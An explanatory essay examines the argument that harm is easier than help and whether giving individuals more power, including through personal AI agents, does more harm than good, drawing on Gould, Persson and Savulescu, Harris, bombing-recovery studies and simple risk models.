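# Whether harm is easier than help, and what that means for empowering individuals

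## What does the argument say?

The asymmetry argument casts doubt on the common hope that the world improves when each person can do more to pursue their own goals. It starts from the familiar observation that wrecking something takes less time and skill than making it. If harm is easier than help, a few people who use new abilities to destroy might do more damage than everyone else can make up for. Scientists and philosophers had developed versions of the argument well before the current wave of AI. It matters more now because AI may give many people abilities that only states or expert teams used to have, and because several large companies have made that kind of empowerment their stated aim.

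### Gould's great asymmetry

In *The Great Asymmetry*, a short essay published in the journal *Science* in 1998, the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that destroying nearly any complex system takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to build it, because such systems grow only in sequence, with each step resting on earlier ones. He built his case on the death of the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, whom the revolutionary government of France guillotined in May 1794 for his role as a tax collector. Lavoisier's friend, the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, remarked that it had taken only an instant to cut off that head and that France might not produce another like it in a century. Similarly, a day of fire undid centuries of building in London. The moa of New Zealand took millions of years to evolve, and the last one died from a single blow or shot.

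Gould then applied this to people. He said that human beings perform 10,000 small, unrecorded acts of kindness for each rare moment of cruelty, and that the one cruelty is enough to balance them. He did not base the figure on a count, but used it to make the point that harm can match help even where harmful acts are very rare. He suspected that average morality had improved a good deal over the past millennium, and that twenty Hitlers had ruled over small groups of Europeans a thousand years ago. Those tyrants had bows, battering rams and a few executioners, whereas a modern tyrant with the same character can arrange the murder of millions within months.

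Gould made this argument to defend science. He wanted to explain why applied knowledge and catastrophe so often go together without concluding that knowledge is bad in itself. He asked who would choose to return to an age of weaker tyrants if it also meant that many children would die. A reader can therefore fully accept the asymmetry between harm and help and still want more science, available to more people. Using the asymmetry to argue against empowering people requires further premises.

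### The premises

In its general form the argument runs as follows.

1. With equal means, one person can do more harm than another can do good.
2. In any large population, some people will want destruction.
3. The means of large-scale destruction are spreading to more people.
4. Nothing offsets the added harm, whether defenses against it or the good that everyone else does with the same abilities.

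Therefore, giving everyone more power to pursue their own goals may do more harm than good.

The closest published version comes from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who in 2008 summed up their case in five numbered claims. Harris (2010) quoted all five in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* to attack them. Three of the claims correspond closely to premises 1 to 3. The fourth is narrower than premise 4 above, because Persson and Savulescu claimed only that humanity cannot become morally better fast enough to remove the danger. They were arguing for "moral bioenhancement", the use of genetic or other biological means to make people more altruistic and fair, so the remedy they had in mind was better character. To reach the general conclusion, one must also show that the harm would not be offset by other things, such as vaccines, policing, secure software or the ordinary good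 that most people do.

Premise 1 also depends on what counts as doing good. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu (2011) define benefiting someone as acting so that the person ends up better off than without the action, and harming as the reverse. On this definition, leaving people alone does not benefit them. If it did, premise 1 would be false, because refraining from killing is easier than killing. They give two reasons for the premise. First, a life depends on countless conditions, and losing any one of them can end it, while preserving it requires keeping them all. Second, there are fewer opportunities to rescue a crowd than to harm one, because a person can rescue a crowd only when something already threatens it and the rescuer happens to be in a position to stop the threat.

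Every step of the argument is disputed. Harris calls premise 1 false, and he disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about whether rescue and prevention can be as quick and as large in scale as killing. He grants that premise 2 may well be true. The disagreement there is about how many people want mass destruction, why they want it, and whether they have the skill and patience to bring it about. The record of past attempts is relevant to that question and also to premise 3, because people who have read how to do something may still be far from able to do it. Others accept that abilities are spreading but deny that destructive ones have to spread with the rest. AI companies now disagree most openly about premise 4, the claim that nothing offsets the harm, since some of them expect defenders to gain more than attackers from the same tools.

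Another objection does not dispute any of the four premises. If individuals do not get this power, someone else will hold it, and a government or company with the decisive means of force, including the strongest AI, might do more harm than any lone attacker. The argument as stated compares a world of empowered individuals with the world as it is. If the real alternative is a concentration of power, the conclusion could change.

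### Three strengths of conclusion

"May do more harm than good" can mean several claims, which people often confuse. The weakest is that a few people do a disproportionate share of the damage. Gould believed this, and someone who believes it can also think that wider empowerment is excellent on balance.

A stronger claim is that empowerment has negative expected value. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A program that has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people, and otherwise saves 20, has a positive expected value of just under ten lives saved, even though disaster is possible. Showing that empowerment has negative expected value requires adding up both its harms and its benefits, and the asymmetry alone does not determine the total. On Gould's own ratio, kindness and cruelty cancel out, so a technology that doubled the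 effect of every act, kind or cruel, would leave the total at zero. The conclusion needs the extra claim that technology multiplies harm more than it multiplies help. Gould's examples of tyrants support that claim, but the fall in child deaths, which he also cites, counts against it.

The remaining claim is that empowering individuals risks ruin, a loss so large that no later gain can make up for it, such as human extinction. This claim does not depend on whether total benefits exceed total harms. A technology could bring large benefits every year but also carry a small yearly chance of ending civilization. Someone who thinks nothing could compensate for that would object to the technology however large the benefits were.

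Persson and Savulescu disagreed with Harris partly over whether they had claimed that scientific progress is worse in one respect or worse overall. Their fifth claim was that it is for the worse "in one respect", because it makes the misuse of powerful weapons more likely. Harris took them to be betting against science overall and called their disclaimer disingenuous. They replied, fairly, that they had never made an overall judgment. But they also reported speculating in a later paper that progress became worse all things considered around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first supplied the means of "Ultimate Harm", and that it stays worse for as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly. Ultimate Harm is an act that makes worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever. They argued that it has no counterpart among good acts, because nobody can guarantee worthwhile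 life forever. They still did not call for a halt to scientific progress, because they thought finding a remedy required more science. Harris does have a point about the earlier paper, though, because they had already called the added risk "unacceptable" there, which is hard to reconcile with having made no overall judgment.

The risk of ruin depends on what remains to be discovered. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether anyone will find a "recipe for ruin": a simple, cheap procedure that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI, expects that people will eventually find some if discovery continues under present institutions, though he admits that this is a judgment he has not argued for in detail. He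 suspects that much of the disagreement comes from training, with physicists and chemists readier than economists to believe that such recipes exist. He adds that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on its surroundings, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's related "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

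### Who does the harm

Premise 2 refers to people who want destruction, which suggests malice, such as hatred or enjoyment of others' suffering. Persson and Savulescu wrote mostly about malicious people, and later explained that they did so because they were arguing for moral enhancement.

Some people who would cause great harm mean well. They hold destructive values, meaning values that require doing great harm to others, as those others would judge it. One example is a person convinced that human extinction would be a mercy to every other species. Gould writes of cruelty and evil, but those words describe such a person poorly. They might be gentle and unselfish in daily life, and they could pass any test that screens for bad intentions. They also pose a problem for Persson and Savulescu's remedy, because more altruism might only make them more determined.

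People can also cause harm by mistake. Harris argues this point by citing the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots and that one could be too many. Persson and Savulescu agreed that incompetence and negligence may be as much of a problem as wickedness. The argument doesn't need premise 2 when the harm is accidental, because anyone who holds a dangerous tool can blunder, not just the small fraction who are malicious.

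### What empowering individuals means now

Empowering individuals means increasing what each person can do to pursue their own goals, whatever those goals are. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stated this most plainly as a company's purpose in *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025. He wanted everyone to have their own superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability, and to direct it "towards what they value in their own lives". He contrasted this with the plans of rivals who, he wrote, would automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on the proceeds.

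A year later, companies were announcing products tied to this aim. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for its user rather than only answering questions. People have used it for modest tasks so far. The Indian Express' *Zuckerberg unveils Muse’s path to personal superintelligence and a new keychain device* (2026) relays examples from Zuckerberg's September keynote: one user found a replacement for a mother-in-law's broken china, and another got $85 off a cable bill. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed the same month with agents called "dots". Sam Altman, its chief executive, compared using one to delegating work to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The asymmetry argument concerns such agents at the level of ability the companies say they are building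 toward, not these current uses.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists empowerment among OpenAI's principles and wants general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. He also warns that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and can imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Zuckerberg concedes less. His August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, directly denies premise 4. It rests safety on a balance of power: if everyone has a superintelligence that is good at computer security, everyone's systems get harder to break into, and the police and the military will have more computing power than the criminals.

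The essay also redefines alignment, the usual name for the work of making AI systems do what people want. Zuckerberg uses it to mean helping each person achieve their own goals rather than the company's. Achieving this would not weaken the asymmetry argument. As Nielsen points out, a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage in the service of a doomsday cult, and what matters is how much power it gives whoever directs it. A system aligned in Zuckerberg's sense would probably help prevent mistakes, since a user who wants no harm benefits from a warning. But it would also help malicious users, and well-meaning users with destructive values. Zuckerberg does allow for "important legal and safety boundaries", but such boundaries work by refusing what the user wants, so any protection against these users comes from limits on alignment as he defines it.

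Refusing is hard because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". The standard example today is biology, where knowledge that helps a scientist design a drug may help someone else design a poison. WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried a report that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, could no longer give an earlier assurance about biological misuse and had restricted a wide range of dual-use research queries in its newer models. Such a broad restriction will also turn away some honest researchers.

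It also works only while the developer controls the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached the frontier of performance in July 2026. In a statement that month, Anthropic opposed a ban on such models but noted that guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, that their use is hard to monitor and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes a letter from 235 companies, which argued that a few closed models create a few single points of failure and that open models let many researchers find flaws and build safeguards. Meta promised in 2025 to be careful about what it open sourced, and in August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would soon resume releasing some open models.

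## Is it easier to destroy than to build?

Premise 1 is that, with equal means, one person can do more harm than another can do good. Its defenders usually say that harm is easier than help, but "easier" has at least four senses. Harm might take less time, less skill or fewer resources, or it might have a higher ceiling, meaning that the most harm one person can do exceeds the most good. An arsonist with a match and no training can burn down a house in an evening, whereas trained builders need months and a great deal of money to put one up. Arson is therefore easier in the first three senses, but its ceiling is no higher, because the arsonist takes away one house and the builders add one. An atomic bomb, by contrast, can wreck a city in seconds, but making the first ones took years of work by some of the world's best physicists. Evidence that harm is easier in one sense may therefore be weak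 evidence that it is easier in the others.

### Counting the ways things can go wrong

Swapping two books at random is much more likely to put a set out of order than to put it back in order. A ten-volume encyclopedia can stand on its shelf in 3,628,800 orders, and only one of them is correct. If the set starts in order, any of the 45 possible swaps spoils it. If two volumes have already changed places, only one of the 45 puts the set right.

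Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, apply similar reasoning to human affairs. The philosopher William MacAskill is optimistic about the distant future because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept his claim about motives but reply that a population with decent motives could still make the world worse, because people also have accidents and cause side effects. These will mostly be harmful, since things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well.

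But the count applies only to blind changes. Anyone who can read the numbers on the spines can find the two misplaced volumes and swap them back. Even a fully jumbled set takes at most nine swaps to sort. So the count mainly supports the claim about skill, that a builder needs knowledge a vandal doesn't. The conclusion about accidents also assumes that things start in good order, because a random change to a broken system has less to spoil. And changes that are mostly bad can still add up to improvement if something filters them. Few mutations help an organism, yet natural selection kept the useful ones and produced the moa whose extinction Gould mourned. People do the same when they abandon failed experiments and repeat successful ones, though this stops working when a single bad trial is fatal.

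### Systems that need every part

Many systems work only if all their parts do. If a system has *n* parts, and each works with probability *p* independently of the others, the whole system works with probability *pⁿ*. With 100 parts that are each 99.9% reliable, it works about 90% of the time. With 1,000 parts, it works only 37% of the time. To get a 100-part system to work 99% of the time, the builder must make every part about 99.99% reliable, while an attacker only has to remove one part to stop it working. Persson and Savulescu have this structure in mind when they compare a person's life to a house of cards.

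Builders can respond by adding spares. Suppose each of the 100 parts gets an equally reliable backup, and the system stops only when both members of some pair fail. A given pair now fails one time in a million, and the system works about 99.99% of the time. Doubling the parts cuts breakdowns by a factor of roughly 950. But an attacker who knows the layout only has to remove two parts instead of one. An attacker who removes two of the 200 parts at random has a 1 in 199 chance of hitting a matching pair. Spares therefore protect much better against accidents than against an informed attacker. The calculation also assumes that parts fail independently, and a fire would destroy a part and its backup together.

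Persson and Savulescu also use the house of cards to argue that saving a life does less good than ending one does harm, even if the two are equally easy. They reason that killing someone is enough to deprive them of all the good their future would have held, but saving them is only one of countless conditions for that future, so the rescuer cannot claim credit for all of it.

This fits badly with their own definition of a benefit, which compares how someone fares with the act and without it. A child saved from drowning who lives another 70 years gains the same 70 years that a murderer would have taken. The same definition weakens a claim in their 2024 paper, that harms can be larger than benefits because the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure. They may well be right about suffering, but a doctor who relieves agony gives the patient as much as a torturer who inflicts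 it would take away. There are still more opportunities to harm, because a torturer can start with anyone, while the doctor needs a patient who is already in agony.

### What a helper needs from other people

Helping someone usually requires knowing what they want and often requires their cooperation. A gift that delights one person may be useless to another, and a teacher can do little for a student who won't study. Harm requires neither, because fire or a blow to the head hurts almost everybody, whether or not they agree to it. Helping on a large scale can require very wide cooperation. Persson and Savulescu point out that the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, from 1967 to 1977, could succeed only by covering every country, including the worst governed.

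Some needs hardly vary from person to person, though. Parents everywhere want their children to survive infancy, and a scientist working on infant mortality doesn't have to know much about any particular family. The people with the strongest claims to have saved millions of lives mostly worked on needs of this kind.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that doing good is more demanding than doing evil because it depends on what a person would do in other circumstances, as well as on what they actually do. He starts from goods that people give one another, which he groups under attachment, virtue and respect. Each comes with a more basic benefit: a friend provides care, an honest person tells the truth, and someone who respects others refrains from interfering with them. Pettit calls these benefits "thin" because providing them is not enough for the fuller good. A person who cares for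 someone only while it is convenient is not a true friend, even if it stays convenient for life. Friendship requires a readiness to care across a range of circumstances, many of which never arise. Doing evil requires no such readiness, since a lie deceives its victim whether or not the liar would have lied on another day. In *Restating the claims*, his 2018 reply to critics, Pettit takes this difference to support "a sort of priority for doing good over doing evil".

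Pettit's thesis is about what a person must be like in order to do good, so it adds little to Premise 1, which is about how much a person can bring about. A vaccine protects a child just as well even if the nurse would have refused to give it for lower pay. Pettit's asymmetry does matter in anything that depends on trust. One betrayal can show that a person was never reliable, but no single kindness can show that they are. That may be why, as Gould wrote, one impulsive murder can destroy trust that thousands of people in a mixed community spent years building.

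### Losses that nobody can reverse

Most broken things can be mended or replaced, but dead people and extinct species cannot. Persson and Savulescu (2024) add that a good life needs constant upkeep, such as food, shelter and medical treatment, whereas its absence needs none, so someone who ends a life has to do nothing more to keep it ended. They also quote MacAskill's point that people who preserve something can still get rid of it later, but nobody can get it back once it is gone.

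Some good acts also have lasting effects. Harris argues that a permanent preventive measure saves lives in every later year, so it may well save more people than the disease ever killed. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century alone, so on this reasoning the benefit of ending it is enormous and still growing. But human extinction would cut short that benefit, along with those of every other good act. The greatest possible harm is therefore larger than the greatest possible benefit, as Persson and Savulescu argued about Ultimate Harm.

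### One idea, many copies

Builders have to put up each house separately, but millions of farmers can plant the same variety of wheat. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed a high-yielding, disease-resistant wheat in Mexico, and the country became self-sufficient in grain. Yields then doubled in India and Pakistan, according to Scientific American's *Norman Borlaug*. Similar work on rice and other cereals led to the rise in harvests known as the Green Revolution.

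*Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar et al., 2020) compared the spread of modern crop varieties between 1961 and 2000 with the survival of more than 600,000 children in 37 developing countries. It estimates that the new crops reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 18%. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* equates this to 3 to 6 million infant deaths averted each year by 2000. Vaccines have had an effect of similar size. The modelling study *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccination against 14 diseases averted 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, 93.7 million of them through measles vaccination.

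It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to any one person. Borlaug's obituaries credited him with saving "hundreds of millions of lives", but he knew that no one scientist could claim all the credit, as History News Network's *Norman Borlaug's Complicated Legacy* recounts. Farmers, governments and other breeders did much of the work, and somebody else would probably have bred similar wheat later. But if one person deserves even 1% of the credit for the Green Revolution's effect in the single year 2000, that person saved between 30,000 and 60,000 infants. By comparison, the Virginia Tech gunman, Persson and Savulescu's example of how easy killing is, murdered 32 people in 2007. The co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015, one of the deadliest people ever to act alone, killed 149 others.

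This comparison is somewhat biased against premise 1, because it counts what other people did afterwards for the benefactor but not for the killer. Gould noted that one assassin's shot can start a war. If the man who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 is responsible for a share of the First World War, he caused far more harm than the shooting itself. A dictator who gives orders to an army can be responsible for millions of deaths. When harms and benefits are counted the same way, the largest of both in history came from people whose acts many others carried further.

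Ordinary people can also do a lot of good if they have long enough. Persson and Savulescu themselves accepted a 2011 estimate that most people in rich countries could save 1,350 lives through lifetime donations to the most effective charities. Even a tenth of that would be more than four times the number of people killed at Virginia Tech. They object that donors share the credit with the aid agencies, and that a fair comparison would imagine a world with equally efficient "harm agencies" and no laws discouraging killing. That might be the right test of whether harm is easier in principle. But the asymmetry argument is about empowering people in the actual world, which has aid agencies and police forces, and where a killer often gets only one attempt while a donor can keep giving for forty years.

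Copying also makes things harder to destroy. Gould wrote that a day of fire destroyed a millennium of knowledge in the library of Alexandria. A single fire could not destroy every copy of a book that thousands of libraries own.

Harmful ideas can spread by copying too, but different people usually do the copying. Farmers wanted the new wheat, so they and their governments did most of the spreading. The need for cooperation slows down a single act of help, but it becomes an advantage once many people want what is offered. Few people will knowingly pass on something that hurts them. Infectious diseases and computer worms are the important exceptions, since they spread without anyone's consent.

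### How bombed cities recovered

Premise 1 also depends on how long damage lasts. If people repair it quickly, an attacker's speed matters less. The best-known evidence comes from Japan, where Allied bombing in the Second World War hit 66 cities. The bombing destroyed almost half of their buildings, about 2.2 million, and two-thirds of their productive capacity. It killed 300,000 people and left 40% of the population homeless.

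The economists Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), used the bombing to test whether a large temporary shock permanently changes a city's size. They followed 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. About 80% of these had escaped almost untouched, so they served as a comparison. The model assumes that each city has an underlying share of the country's population and that a shock pushes it away from that share. A fraction of the shock, ρ (rho), survives into the next period. The damage is permanent if ρ is 1, and the city has fully recovered by the end of the period if ρ is 0.

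To estimate ρ, they tested how well a city's growth between 1940 and 1947 predicted its growth between 1947 and 1960. The coefficient equals ρ − 1, so 0 would mean no recovery and −1 full recovery. Bombing was not the only thing that affected wartime growth, so they used only the part predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings per resident. The coefficient was −1.05, meaning the typical city had regained its old relative size within 15 years of the war's end. When they allowed for how fast each city was growing before the war, the estimated recovery was slower, about three-quarters complete by 1960 and fully complete by 1965. Government money for rebuilding explained little of the recovery. In the worst-hit cities, which grew by 55% to 96%, it accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

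Most of the people these cities lost had fled and could come back. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of residents. Death rates were much higher in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% and 8.5% of the population, and survivors faced discrimination and fear of radiation. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, although Hiroshima took somewhat longer. Hiroshima's population grew from 137,197 in November 1945 to 1,169,111 in August 2025 (City of Hiroshima, *Hiroshima today*), though mergers with neighboring towns account for part of the increase. In a follow-up study, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2004) found that bombed cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before the bombing.

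Recovery may not have been inevitable. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, studied Hiroshima block by block and found that its destroyed center was the main business hub again within five years. They attribute this to people and firms wanting to be near one another, not to the site's natural advantages, and their model has a second stable outcome in which the center never recovers. Differences within cities can also persist. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* links the firebombing of Tokyo to slightly worse social and economic outcomes in parts of the city decades later, even though the city as a whole had recovered.

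The Japanese studies measure the size and structure of cities. A city can regain its size by attracting newcomers, but the 300,000 people who died remain a permanent loss. Losing people can also do lasting damage to institutions. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the wartime bombing of buildings affected science in Germany. Losing 10% of the scientists cut research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the long run, while losing 10% of the buildings cut it by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. Many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, so the world lost less than Germany did. Waldinger also cautioned, in a summary for LSE, that science now depends much more on expensive equipment, which might make buildings matter more today.

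Japan also had a lot left to rebuild with. Most of its cities were nearly intact, and most of its people had survived, along with their knowledge. A catastrophe that struck everywhere at once would leave no untouched region to send help. Persson and Savulescu suspect that survivors would then fight over scarce resources and undo whatever recovery they had made, which the evidence from Japan can neither confirm nor rule out.

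### The work behind a sudden attack

On the night of March 9, 1945, more than 300 American bombers attacked Tokyo, burned 16 square miles of the city and killed at least 80,000 people. The raid lasted three hours, but as Davis and Weinstein describe, American forces had needed years to become capable of it. In the first year of the war they managed a single raid on Japan, which had little more than psychological impact. Later attacks from China achieved little because the flights were too long and supplies too hard to deliver. The heavy raids could begin only after the United States had captured islands within range, built enough aircraft and learned from practice. The atomic bombs took even more preparation. The Manhattan Project, which built them, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

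Comparisons of speed often leave out this preparation on one side. Persson and Savulescu wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the couple of minutes the Virginia Tech gunman took to kill 32 people, a claim Harris called "manifestly absurd". Someone who raises a fire alarm in a school may save more people in less time, and in 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger, helped stop a bomber on an airliner carrying 290. Giving polio vaccine on sugar lumps to a line of 32 children is also quick. The vaccine took decades to develop, but so did the semiautomatic handgun. Harris is right that the last step is fast on both sides, though chances to rescue a crowd do come up less often than chances to attack one, as Persson and Savulescu say. Vaccination doesn't have that limit, because there are always more children to protect.

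Persson and Savulescu also claim that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no instrument that could do a comparable amount of good. This is false if we count only the harm and good done so far. The two atomic bombs dropped in war killed around 100,000 people at once, and vaccines have saved more than a thousand times as many. The claim is much more plausible if we consider what existing nuclear arsenals could do in a single war.

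### Where the premise holds

Harm takes less time, skill and resources than help when the target is a single living thing, a machine without spares, or trust between people. Fire can destroy a city quickly, but the people who burned cities in the 1940s needed a great deal of skill and money, and their victims rebuilt within a generation. Knowledge that exists in many copies is even harder to destroy.

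Premise 1 describes the past least well when it comes to the ceiling, the most harm or good one person can do. People acting alone have killed dozens or hundreds, while a few benefactors have probably saved many thousands, even if most of the credit goes to those who helped them. But extinction would be worse than any good act could be good. So far, it has taken thousands of people to build the means of killing on a very large scale. That has been an obstacle for anyone acting alone, but it no longer is for a person who can get a finished weapon or have a machine do the work.

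## How can a few harmful people outweigh many helpful ones?

Whether a few harmful people could outweigh everyone else depends on how common they are, how much damage each can do, and whether later gains can make up for that damage.

### When later gains can make up for losses

Suppose that a fraction *f* of people each do an amount of harm *h*, and that everyone else does an amount of good *b*. In a population of *N* people, the total harm is *fNh* and the total good is (1 − *f*)*Nb*. The harm is larger when

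*h*/*b* > (1 − *f*)/*f*.

If 1% of people are harmful, each of them has to do more than 99 times as much harm as an ordinary person does good to outweigh everyone else. If only one person in a million is harmful, the ratio has to be about a million. The same formula applies to Gould's claim that 10,000 kindnesses balance one cruelty, though he counts acts instead of people.

A ratio of a million may be within reach if the average good is small. Suppose a new tool gives each ordinary user one extra day of healthy life a year. Among a million users, that comes to about 2,740 years of life. If a murder victim loses 40 years on average, one harmful user can cancel the gain by killing 69 people a year. That is still a lot for one person to do every year. And *h* is an average over all the harmful people, including those who fail, so if 99 out of 100 accomplish nothing, the one who succeeds has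 to kill about 6,800 people a year.

Such averages are hard to estimate when rare events dominate them. If one harmful person in 10,000 kills a million people and the rest kill nobody, the average is 100 victims per harmful person. But someone who studied 1,000 of these people would have a 90% chance of finding no deaths. The same problem affects estimates of the good that people do, because a survey of ordinary users would probably miss a person who will do as much good as Borlaug did.

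Wider empowerment can shift the balance toward harm by multiplying *h* by more than it multiplies *b*. It can also increase *f*, since some people who would never spend years preparing an attack might carry one out if it took an afternoon.

### When one success is enough

In the additive case, a good year can pay for a bad one. After ruin there are no more good years. Suppose that each of *N* people has a probability *p* of causing ruin, independently of the others. A given person refrains or fails with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that nobody causes ruin is (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*, and the risk is

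1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

With a billion people and a *p* of one in a billion, the risk is 63%. With 100 million people and the same *p*, it is 9.5%. Population size cancels out of the additive comparison, because ten times as many people do ten times the harm and ten times the good. But it greatly affects this risk, so spreading dangerous abilities more widely can be a mistake even if the people who gain them are no worse than those who already had them.

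*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives a version of this formula that includes time. If *E* people or groups have the means to end civilization, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year, civilization survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)*ᴱʸ*. Its median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*) years. If *E* grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

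To estimate *E*, Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same equation and gives a median survival time for civilization of 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending it. If the work also required a lot of money, so that only 2,755 entities could do it, the median would be 251 years. These figures illustrate the formula but are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million chance, and Sotos assumed a technique that no one had yet described. Publishing five papers is also weak evidence that someone could carry out an attack on that scale.

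### How much the assumptions matter

The 63% figure assumes that an average of one person would cause ruin, but the same average can produce very different risks. If one person is certain to cause ruin and nobody else ever would, the average is still one but the risk is 100%. Sotos gives a similar example and concludes that any spread in *P* around its mean makes survival less likely. That is true when people differ from one another, but not when the uncertainty is about something they all share, such as whether a cheap method of causing ruin exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a method exists, and that if it does, each of a billion people has a one-in-100-million chance of using it. Each person's average chance of causing ruin is still one in a billion, but the overall risk is only 10%.

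The risk also depends on whether people act independently. People who want destruction may join the same movement or copy the same example. If they always came in groups of ten, an average of one person would mean usually none and occasionally ten, and the risk would be 9.5%. But members of a group can pool their skills and money, and a famous attack may inspire people who would otherwise not have tried, so these links can also raise *p*. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models the spread of nuclear weapons among states, treats each event as independent for convenience and acknowledges that real decisions are not.

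The simple formula also assumes that everyone has the same means to cause harm. Sotos instead counted only people who could both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. For nuclear weapons, he put that number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although many more people know roughly how a bomb works.

Finally, the formula leaves out defense. If defenders stop 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the 63% risk falls to 9.5%, and if they stop 99%, it falls to 1%. Defense is the only way helpful people can affect the result, since none of their other good works appear in the formula. It also gets harder as more people gain the means to do harm. Each time their number grows tenfold, defenders have to cut the share of attempts that get through by 90% to keep the risk the same. Even a 1% risk is high if it recurs every year, because it adds up to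 63% over a century.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied these two kinds of arithmetic more generally. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how individual efforts combine to produce a public good, which benefits everyone in a community whether or not they helped provide it. Sometimes the efforts add up. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it gets the largest single contribution, as when many people pursue a prize and one success is enough for everyone.

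In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian uses a city under attack to show how individual efforts can combine. If the strength of the city's wall depends on the total work put into it, every builder's effort adds to the city's safety. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. If the city has several walls, one inside another, its safety depends on the highest one.

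Adding people has opposite effects under the last two rules. Suppose each person's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Among nine people, the lowest effort averages 0.1 and the highest 0.9. Among 99 people, the lowest averages 0.01 and the highest 0.99. Varian shows in a more general model that systems relying on total effort become more reliable as the number of people grows, while weakest-link systems become less reliable. The decline happens only because people differ, since adding people to a weakest-link system has no effect when everyone in the model has the same costs and benefits.

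Giving more people the means to cause ruin makes ruin more likely, just as giving more people the means to find a cure makes a cure more likely, and the same formula gives both probabilities. If each of a billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of making some great discovery, there is a 63% chance that somebody will make it. The formula alone gives no reason to fear ruin more than to hope for a discovery, but ruin would also end the benefits of every earlier discovery, while a discovery protects people only from the threats it addresses.

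The weakest-link rule is especially hard on defenders when the attacker can choose where to strike. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) presents a result for games in which two sides divide limited budgets among several targets, and the defender loses everything if any target falls. In these games, defending n targets is as hard as defending one target against an attacker with n times the budget. With equal budgets, the defender succeeds half the time with one target but only 5% of the time with ten, and needs ten times the attacker's budget to get back to half. Governments usually outspend lone attackers by far more than that, but the advantage shrinks with every new target.

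People's willingness to contribute also depends on the rule. Hirshleifer found that communities come closer to providing enough of a public good under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, and fall further short under the best-shot rule. People who neglect their link suffer when the chain breaks, but people who want a cure can leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. So a billion potential discoverers may produce less than the formula predicts, because many won't try.

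Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule helped explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behavior, because people tend to do their duty when their community's survival may depend on each of them. But this gives no reassurance about people with destructive values, who may want the community to fail.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Whether one person could ever do enough harm to outweigh everyone else's help depends on which technologies are possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck more than care.

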